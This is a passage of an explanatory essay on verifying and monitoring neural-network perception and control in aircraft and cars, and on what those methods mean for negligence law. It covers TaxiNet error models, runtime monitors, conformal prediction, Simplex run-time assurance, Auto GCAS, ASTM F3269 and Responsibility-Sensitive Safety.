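To make this possible, they shrank every picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels and replaced their best generator with a simpler one trained to imitate it. They also narrowed the allowed range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because extreme values produced odd-looking pictures. That was a reasonable choice, but it shows how much the theorem depends on the generator, since the theorem covers only pictures the generator can produce. As a check, the team measured how far each training image was from the nearest picture the generator could produce. This can reveal that the generator leaves out centreline dashes, but not that it leaves out rain if the training images contain none. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

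A range of ±0.8 also has no physical meaning that an airport could use. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore built a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so that the conditions a proof covers can be stated in physical terms. On a benchmark in which a car must brake in time, using colour images, their procedure either proved safety or found a failure for more than 80% of the starting conditions. Nobody had previously reported verification results for the colour-image version. For taxiing, they tested only how faithful the generated images were and did not attempt a proof.

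This would be more useful to a court because an expert could compare the range of lighting in the proof with the lighting at the time of an accident, which nobody could do with ±0.8. The expert would still have to show that the generator draws those conditions accurately.

### From error rates to a Markov model

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, took the second approach with TaxiNet itself. They treated the camera and the network as one box that turns the aircraft's true position into an estimated position, sometimes wrongly. Their method is compositional, which means they measured this box separately and then combined it with models of the controller and the aircraft. The size of the network does not affect the calculation.

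They first divided the cross-track error into five bands (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the heading into three (straight, left and right). Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures from Boeing with known positions and counted its outputs. The results for the heading were as follows.

| True heading | Pictures | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
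| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These rates go into a Markov model, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. At each step, the model draws a random estimate according to the measured rates, the controller picks a command, and the aircraft moves to a new band or heading.

When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, the network places it in the centre band with probability 0.842 and gets the heading right with probability 0.675. The study treats these two errors as independent for simplicity, so both estimates are right with probability 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568. In a further 4.5% of cases, the two errors cancel out and the controller still goes straight. That leaves a 26.6% chance of a needless right turn and a 12.1% chance of a needless left turn.

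The aircraft can leave the taxiway in as few as three steps. It turns right unnecessarily (probability 0.266), fails to correct and drifts to the far right (0.199), and fails to correct again (0.172). The probability of this sequence is about 0.9%. The same sequence to the left is more than a hundred times less likely, because TaxiNet is much better at recognising that the aircraft is pointing left.

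A program called PRISM adds up all such paths for longer runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot its results without giving the numbers, but they also publish the model, from which one can calculate that the aircraft breaks one of its two limits after about 46 steps on average. This is not a forecast for real aircraft, because in the model a single bad command can move the aircraft across a whole band, while a real controller makes many small corrections. The model is more useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, such as the poor estimates when the aircraft points right.

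The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions never change. Even if both assumptions hold, the measured rates are only estimates. The team calculated confidence intervals to allow for this, but could not get beyond three moves of the aircraft within two hours per calculation.

### Adding a runtime guard

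The same study adds a guard that checks for activation patterns, combinations of values inside the network that tend to accompany mistakes. On a separate set of 5,554 pictures, the team recorded the values of 160 neurons near the end of the network and noted whether each estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A learning program then searched for rules that separate good estimates from bad ones. One rule, which sets eight conditions on the neurons' values, matched 755 of the pictures, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them.

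The guard checks these rules each time the network runs. If a picture matches a rule, the system discards the picture and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system stops or enters a fail-safe state.

The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test pictures, or 17.9%. Removing them raised the share with the right heading band from 70% to 76%, and the share with the right cross-track band from 62% to 66%. In the Markov model, the guard lowers the chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps from 0.9% to 0.4%, and raises the average time before the aircraft breaks a limit from about 46 steps to about 87.

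The published counts also allow a rough estimate of the guard's miss rate. Without the guard, TaxiNet put 3,333 pictures in the wrong heading band, and the guard missed 2,190 of those, or 66%. It also rejected 840 pictures whose heading band was right. Neither number is exact, because the team built the rules to catch a slightly different error. The guard can prevent more than half of the quickest exits even though it misses two thirds of these mistakes, because leaving the taxiway takes several bad estimates in a row and the guard only has to interrupt the sequence.

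Causation in a negligence claim is therefore better assessed by comparing accidents with and without the guard than by the miss rate per picture, which could be badly misleading. Even then, causation may be a close question, because in this model the guard prevents 57% of exits within three steps but reduces the rate of exits over long runs by less than half.

The model probably underestimates how often the guard would stop the aircraft. If each picture has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about three in a hundred million. But real pictures taken moments apart share the same light, and a low sun could easily cause ten rejections in a row.

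### Bright and dark taxiways

The network's accuracy depends heavily on the light. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading band correctly for 91% of the bright pictures and 54% of the dark ones. The researchers then built a separate Markov model for each set and calculated the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps, for an aircraft that very probably starts straight and on the line.

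The probability was 3.0% in constant bright light, 55.1% in constant darkness, and 32.3% when 20 bright steps were followed by 20 dark ones. A model that pooled all the pictures, as the earlier study had done, gave 30.7%, which is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for darkness. Pooling treats the light as if it changed at random from one step to the next, but a dark taxiway tends to stay dark.

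A developer could hardly call a crash in the dark unforeseeable if sorting its own test pictures by brightness would have revealed the problem. Restricting the system to bright conditions would have been an easy precaution.

Operators do not always know in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule that covers any order of conditions. Suppose the chance of an error in each stretch is at most ε, and each stretch leaves the aircraft in a condition good enough to start the next. Over k stretches, the chance of an error is then at most

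1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If ε is 5% per stretch, the upper limit on the risk over ten stretches is 40%, though the true risk may be lower.

Error rates measured at one airport may not hold at another, so they have to be checked. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use a range for each error rate and prove a safety level that holds anywhere within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that its error rates fall within the ranges. The result combines a confidence level and a safety level, for example 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. They tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill, not on aircraft, but it addresses the TaxiNet study's untested assumption that error rates carry over to a new environment.

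### Judging a network without the right answer

A monitor on a moving aircraft cannot compare the network's estimate with the true position, because the network is needed only when the true position is unavailable. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works and describes the same difficulty across the field. Engineers usually rely on indirect signs instead, such as a change in the inputs or in the distribution of outputs.

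Out-of-distribution detection is the most common of these. The monitor scores how much each picture differs from the training data, for example by measuring how far the network's internal values are from those that training pictures typically produce. Engineers then choose a threshold that, say, 99% of ordinary pictures pass, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% on such pictures. They cannot calculate the miss rate in the same way, because it depends on which strange pictures turn up. If the training data contained plenty of dark taxiways, a dark picture would get a normal score even if the network's estimate was poor.

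A monitor can also check whether the network's estimates make sense over time. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) pessimistically assume that TaxiNet could output anything. They use models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate which sequences of estimates can never lead to an accident, and the monitor aborts as soon as the network's output departs from those sequences. In their smallest example, with nine possible estimates, the monitor needs only seven states.

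The method works much like dead reckoning. The model specifies the starting position and the effect of every command, so the sequence of commands determines where the aircraft must be. The monitor can then reject any estimate that would trigger a dangerous turn from that position. This guarantee requires no description of the camera images, but it holds only if the aircraft responds exactly as the model predicts, which a wet surface or a strong crosswind could prevent.

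The same calculation yields a specification for the network. For example, if the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates are safe because they make the controller turn left, even though two of the three are wrong. Requiring the network to give one of these three estimates is more sensible than requiring a perfect estimate, and engineers can test this requirement on any picture for which they know the aircraft's true position.

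He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, worked with two trained networks for a similar task at NASA. One had a small bias on one side of the centerline, while the other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. Their monitor uses signals available on board to choose the network that suits the situation, and it switches to a trusted fallback if neither does. The reliability of that choice depends on how accurately earlier simulations mapped where each network performs well.

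### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Let X be a new picture, Y the true position and C(X) the set. For a chosen error level α, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The method needs calibration pictures that were not used in training and for which the aircraft's position is known. Suppose there are 999 of them and α is 10%. The engineers run the network on each picture, list the errors in order of size and take the 900th smallest, say 2.5 metres. In operation, the prediction set is every position within 2.5 metres of the network's estimate. If the network places the aircraft 1 metre left of the line, the set runs from 3.5 metres left to 1.5 metres right.

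This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new picture from the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, but it does require the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration pictures and the new one is equally probable. Independent samples from the same conditions meet this requirement, but daytime calibration pictures followed by a picture at night do not.

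The guarantee also holds only on average across pictures. Suppose 80% of the pictures are bright, and the set contains the true position for 98% of bright pictures but only 58% of dark ones. The overall rate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, as promised, even though the set is wrong for 42% of dark pictures. Engineers could fix this by calibrating separately for bright and dark pictures, if they have enough of each and the system can tell them apart. The guarantee would still average over other differences, such as wet and dry concrete.

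*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies the method to a simulated taxiing task in which a network must choose among 15 possible states. A controller could use the method's set of predicted states by accepting only commands that are safe for every state in it. A very large set might leave no safe command, which is a useful warning. But with α at 10%, the true state may be outside the set for one picture in ten, so the controller needs a much smaller α or some tolerance for occasional errors.

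### Measuring a monitor

Whatever kind of monitor engineers choose, they can measure its miss rate on cases where they know the right answer. Suppose it raises an alarm in all of 3,000 independent dangerous cases. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a perfect record is

(1 − p)^3000.

For p = 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. A monitor with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to pass the test, so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, when a test finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about three divided by the number of cases. A single miss among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and showing that the rate is at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a miss.

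This is the same calculation that bounds a network's error rate from 3,000 correct pictures, but the evidence is harder to get because every case has to be dangerous. If one picture in a thousand is dangerous, the engineers need about three million labelled pictures to find 3,000. They can create dangerous cases in a simulator instead, but the limit then applies only to the simulator. The runs also take time. In He and Schumann's set-up, one simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, so 3,000 would take more than six days on one machine.

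The cases must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one foggy morning are closer to one case than to 3,000. Even a correctly calculated limit holds only for the mix of cases tested. Suppose the engineers tested only by day, but a tenth of all dangerous cases occur at night and the monitor misses 20% of those. The overall miss rate is then at least 2%, twenty times the limit they reported.

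A low miss rate is also of little use without the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that raises an alarm at every picture never misses anything. On a ten-minute taxi with one picture per second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of safe pictures would give the crew about six false alarms. If one picture in 10,000 is dangerous, there would be about a hundred false alarms for every real one.

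Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the aircraft stops. That would remove many isolated false alarms, but the aircraft would keep moving in the meantime. At 5 metres per second it covers 15 metres in three seconds, and if it points 10 degrees away from the line, it moves 2.6 metres sideways, about a third of the distance from the centreline to the edge. False alarms are a bigger problem for Păsăreanu and colleagues' dead-reckoning monitor. It never misses a dangerous estimate in their model, but the probability that it aborts the run approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The more accurate of the two TaxiNet versions they tested delays this considerably, so improving the network may reduce false alarms more than adjusting the monitor would.

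It also helps if the monitor ignores problems that cannot matter at the moment. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions behind a proof while the system runs. In their example, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline, and its safety proof assumes, among other things, that its detector accurately measures the distance to any obstacle. When the detector reports no obstacle, the controller does not use that distance, so doubts about its accuracy need not raise an alarm. It still matters whether the detector has missed an obstacle altogether. On a taxiway, engineers could likewise tolerate a larger position error when the aircraft is on the centreline than when it is a metre from the edge. The monitor would need a source other than the camera to distinguish the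 two cases.

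## A trusted backup for an untrusted pilot: run-time assurance in aircraft

An aircraft on a taxiway can stop when a monitor raises an alarm, but in the air something else has to take over the controls while there is still time to recover. The best-known design for this kind of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, dates the name to 1998. The computer scientist Lui Sha later described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

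A Simplex system has two controllers, a primary and a backup. The primary flies the aircraft almost all the time and may be a neural network, a human pilot or any software too complicated to verify fully. The backup is simple enough to verify and often consists of a single fixed manoeuvre. A monitor checks the aircraft's position and speed many times a second. If waiting longer would be unsafe, a switch passes the backup's commands to the aircraft instead of the primary's.

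Run-time assurance suits machine learning because the safety proof does not depend on how the primary controller works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), points out that the proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it after an update. A supplier could retrain its network every week and keep the same monitor.

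### Why the switch has to come early

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which no rule is broken at that moment. The safe set contains only the states from which the backup can keep the system within the rules from then on. A car two feet from a wall and driving toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set, because it has not hit anything yet, but not in the safe set.

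Write φ(t; x) for the state the system reaches if the backup takes over in state x and stays in control for t seconds. The safe set is then

{x : φ(t; x) is in the constraint set for every t ≥ 0}.

The primary controller can issue any command while the system is inside this set, as long as the monitor switches to the backup before the next command would take the system outside it, where the backup will fail too.

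Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at speed v. Its brakes respond after a delay τ and then slow it at a rate b. The distance it needs is

d = vτ + v²/(2b).

A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 2 metres during a 0.2-second delay and another 10 metres while braking at 5 m/s², so the monitor must order braking no later than 12 metres from the obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 1 metre between checks. The monitor must therefore order braking if a check finds the vehicle 12.5 metres away, because only 11.5 metres would be left at the next check.

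Now suppose the distance sensor reads 3 metres too far. When it shows 12 metres, the obstacle is 9 metres away. The vehicle uses up 2 metres before the brakes respond and has 7 left in which to slow down, so it hits the obstacle at

√(10² − 2 × 5 × 7) = √30 ≈ 5.5 m/s,

or about 20 km/h. The proof of the 12-metre rule is still correct. A wet road that cut the braking to 3 m/s² would do similar damage even with a perfect sensor, with an impact at 6.3 m/s.

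Engineers can allow for such errors with a margin. If the sensor is never wrong by more than 3 metres, switching at a reading of 15 metres is safe on a dry road. The margin causes more unnecessary braking, and someone has to show that the error never exceeds 3 metres. In a negligence case, the choice of margin and the evidence for it would probably matter more than the proof.

### Computing and enforcing the safe set

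For a vehicle on a straight road, one formula describes the whole safe set. An aircraft has many more variables, and computing the set in advance is often impractical because the work grows so quickly with their number. The usual alternative is for the monitor to calculate, during the flight, where the primary's next command would take the aircraft and simulate the backup manoeuvre from there. The monitor accepts the command only if the simulated flight breaks no limit and ends in a condition the aircraft can safely maintain, such as circling at a constant height.

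Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could reach under any disturbance within stated limits, whereas a single simulation assumes that the model is exact. If the braking in the example could be anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s², the vehicle would stop between 10.3 and 14.5 metres after the order to brake, so the monitor would have to switch at 14.5 metres. The guarantee would still not cover the wet road, where braking is 3 m/s².

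Switching straight from free driving to full braking is rough on passengers and machinery. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the controller must always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. As h gets smaller, it may only fall more slowly, so it can never drop below zero. For the vehicle, ignoring the delay, a natural choice is h = d − v²/(2b), which is the distance that would be left over after a full stop. The condition then becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

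a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle must not accelerate at 20 metres from the obstacle, must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder at 15 metres, and must brake fully at 10 metres. A filter passes the primary's command if it meets the limit and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The shield removes unsafe actions before the program can take them. At 12.5 metres, for example, it would leave only braking. Developers can also penalise unsafe actions in the reward, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this does not guarantee safety in operation.

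If engineers can certify only a small part of the true safe set, the backup will interrupt the primary more often than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem for mobile robots by computing the safe set for the current situation during operation and choosing among several backups. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup's output during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance. Such a system keeps the last plan that passed the check and follows it if the backup fails to find a new one, so even a neural network can serve as the backup.

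### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

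Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with a human as the primary controller. It repeatedly simulates one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and compares the simulated path with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the path meets the terrain, the system takes over. To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers concluded that pilots would not consider an intervention a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

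The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and preventing collisions came only third. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues consider the order of these requirements critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

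AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, including one over Alaska in June 2020. The totals probably differ because they date from different times.

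AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which account for three quarters of deaths in that aircraft. The 98% figure is an estimate, and a list of saves cannot confirm it because the list leaves out emergencies in which the system did not act. The individual saves are still very good evidence that the system prevented those crashes. In the Arizona case, the pilot was unconscious, the aircraft was diving, and the radio calls had no effect. But the primary controller was human, so the record shows that the design can work, but not how it performs with a neural network at the controls.

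### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that an AI agent can fly it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, describes flights for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the military research agency DARPA. An agent can fly the aircraft in live air-to-air engagements, but the set-up does not include real-world sensors or uncooperative adversaries. The flights are therefore weak evidence about run-time assurance in combat, where a wrong sensor reading could defeat the monitor as it did in the braking example.

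Detailed measurements of what safety limits do on this aircraft come from flights with a human pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-load and position. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup, which is a level 180-degree turn:

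command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The weight λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set and reaches 1 at its edge, so the pilot gradually loses control as the aircraft nears the edge and regains it as the aircraft turns away.

The team reports success at all fourteen test points. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it did not cross a virtual fence even while the pilot was trying to bank towards it. But the measured g-load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails kept the commanded load within the limits, but the aircraft's response overshot because its actuators behave in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The model also treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. Li and colleagues describe this gap between a guarantee about a model and one about the real machine. The overshoot did no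 harm because an F-16 can withstand far more than the test's 4 g limit.

In principle, a neural network could replace the human pilot, because the guarantee does not depend on the pilot's intentions. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested this in simulation, using a network trained by reinforcement learning and a detailed model of the X-62A. The filter prevented violations after the researchers tuned its parameters. They had developed it for a simpler model, so for the detailed one they relied on tuning and simulation as well as a proof.

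### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards organisation ASTM first published F3269 in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for unmanned aircraft. It lets a designer include a "complex function", meaning any component, such as a neural network, that was not developed using accepted aviation practices. The components that keep this function in check are the monitor, the switch, the backup (which the standard calls a recovery function) and an input manager. Each must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that it was developed rigorously.

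The input manager checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor uses it. One check is whether independent measurements agree. In the braking example, the manager could compare changes in the measured distance with wheel speed. That would expose a sensor whose reading suddenly jumped by 3 metres, but not one that had always read 3 metres too far.

The designer also has to set two boundaries. The predefined bounds are the limits of safe operation, and any violation of them counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The monitor acts earlier, at the trigger threshold. In the braking example, the obstacle is the bound and 12 metres is the threshold.

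The designer then works out the coverage, the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe a draft of the 2021 edition, say the designer must either extend the coverage to any missing conditions or prohibit operating in them. For example, if the vehicle's distance sensor has a range of 50 metres, the vehicle may not go faster than about 21 m/s, because above that speed it needs more than 50 metres to stop.

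They also state that the monitor and the backup need the level of assurance that the function they constrain would otherwise have needed. If a failure of the neural network could destroy the aircraft, engineers must develop the monitor to the strictest level. The standard therefore moves assurance work from the network to simpler components that engineers know how to assure. ASTM lists cheaper updates as a benefit, because a designer can change the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

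Under F3269, designers derive and verify the detailed requirements for their own aircraft, so two compliant aircraft may have very different bounds and coverage.

### Monitoring the whole system instead of verifying the model

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, apply this approach to perception. They propose monitoring the whole system's behaviour against a formal contract, rather than trying to validate a neural network perfectly before release, which they consider futile. Engineers write the contract in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time, and software turns it into a monitor. If the system breaks the contract, the monitor triggers a separately verified fallback, such as a controlled emergency stop.

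Yang and Wang tested the monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The contract applied to any object that the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object stayed in that area, the network had to detect it with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

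The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one of those 29, a low sun hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 frames, and the monitor reacted because a person it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs and used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needed.

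These results are encouraging for such a simple contract, but 31 failures are a small sample. Even if the runs were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 21%. In both missed cases, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The contract did not apply because it covered only objects that the network had classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest adding a rule that the network must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. But a car on a real road has no list of true pedestrians to check against, so it would need another reliable sensor to apply that rule.

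The NASA researcher Goodloe makes the same point more generally in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. A monitor can check whether an aircraft has stayed inside a virtual fence, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. Contracts about consistency over time, like the one that caught the glare failure, partly solve this problem.

The experiment also ended with the alarm and did not test any fallback manoeuvre. With the delay and brakes of the earlier example, a car can stop within 30 metres only if its speed is at most about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h. At higher speeds, even an instant alarm about a pedestrian 30 metres away would come too late.

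Yang and Wang suggest that a monitor could meet a lower safety level than the function it protects, for example the automotive level ASIL B for a function that requires ASIL D, the highest. Nagarajan and colleagues' rule for aircraft would not allow this. The two rules are for different industries, but the aviation rule seems right for a network with no assurance of its own, because safety then depends entirely on the monitor and the fallback.

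### Whether the learned part still needs assurance

If the monitor and backup guarantee safety whatever the primary controller does, the network itself needs almost no assurance for a limit such as a virtual fence, provided the position data are reliable and the backup is well tested. But Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it, and simple arithmetic supports this.

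If the network endangers the aircraft once every 100 flight hours, and the monitor or backup fails in one of every 1,000 such cases, there will be an accident every 100,000 hours. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Meeting that standard with the same monitor and backup would require a network that endangers the aircraft no more than once in a million hours, and the developer would need evidence about the network to show that.

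The calculation also assumes that the network and the monitor fail independently, which is unlikely if they share a sensor. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) considers a taxiing aircraft with dirt or an insect on its camera lens. A monitor that used only that camera might accept the network's wrong estimate. The paper's design can give the monitor separate data, for example from redundant sensors or the pilot. Testing the network with a dirty lens would be sensible whatever monitor it has.

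In some situations no fallback is good enough. In the braking example, if a pedestrian steps out 7 metres ahead, the vehicle will hit them at about 7 m/s even if the monitor reacts at once. A vehicle that had already slowed to 6 m/s because of parked cars would stop in less than 5 metres. Engineers could add a rule about slowing down near parked cars, but the monitor would then have to recognise parked cars, the kind of perception task that made the network necessary.

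Fallbacks can also create danger. An emergency stop on a fast road may cause a rear-end collision, and Yang and Wang acknowledge that needless braking on a clear highway is hazardous. When there are several hazards at once, a backup that responds to the most urgent one may make another worse. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that avoids the ground and then crosses a virtual fence. They also note that run-time assurance adds components that can fail and points an attacker can target, and they advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job. A network that rarely needs the fallback exposes people to these risks less often.

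People who plan real flight tests combine run-time assurance with other precautions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. A run-time assurance system would prevent collisions, but the plan also calls for simulating every scenario beforehand, leaving extra space between the aircraft, and having a human safety pilot ready to take control at any time. Given that specialists in the method take these precautions, a developer who skipped testing its network because a monitor was in place would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

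## Writing the duty of care as mathematics: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A monitor that can take control of a car needs a precise limit to enforce, and on a public road that limit depends on what other drivers might do. No car can be safe against everything they might do. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, a car's software cannot stop the vehicles on either side from steering into it.

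Human drivers rely on the assumption that others will behave more or less reasonably. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed writing such assumptions as numbers. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel bought that year. They say their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises an interpretation of the duty of care. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

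"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that safety must be proved because test driving could never supply enough evidence. It estimates that human driving leads to about one death per million hours and that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

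### Five rules

RSS starts from five rules that resemble advice to a learner driver:

1. Do not hit the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and do not take it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The mathematical version of these rules must match how people understand the law. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" calls this soundness, a word that has a different meaning in formal verification. The rules must also allow normal driving. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to slow down would be careful, but in most countries it would block traffic. Finally, engineers must be able to prove that a car follows the rules, which is impossible if a harmless-looking action can lead to a blameworthy accident much later.

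### The safe following distance

The first rule shows how the method works. Take two cars in one lane, the rear car travelling at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate b_front. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_own until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars would not touch even then. The smallest safe gap is

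d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_own) − v_f²/(2b_front),

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 26 metres before it starts to brake, and by then it is moving at 27 m/s, so it needs another 91 metres to stop. The front car stops within 39 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 26 + 91 − 39 = 78 metres.

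When the gap is smaller than d, the situation is dangerous and the model requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not start moving.

### The proof

The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_front and never rolls backwards. It also assumes that b_own is smaller than b_front, so after the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, and the formula keeps it from closing at either point.

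The rest of the proof is an induction, which shows for one stretch of the drive after another that no collision happens. Every stretch begins in a situation that is not dangerous. The first begins when the rear car moves off, which it may not do in a dangerous situation. If the gap then stays safe, no collision can happen, because the gap has to become unsafe before it closes completely. If the gap does become unsafe, at that moment it is still as large as d, the room a proper response needs. The rear car can therefore brake without a collision until the gap is safe or it has stopped. A new stretch begins when the gap is safe again and the rear car is moving. Since no stretch contains a collision, a car that always responds properly never hits the car ahead.

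On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Who must respond depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. A car following another in the same lane is already too close sideways, so it must brake if it also gets too close lengthwise. If the other driver does not respond properly, the fifth rule requires an evasive manoeuvre, provided a legal one exists.

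Under the model, a road user is responsible for an accident if they failed to respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everyone responded properly, a result they call "utopia".

### The legal judgment inside the parameters

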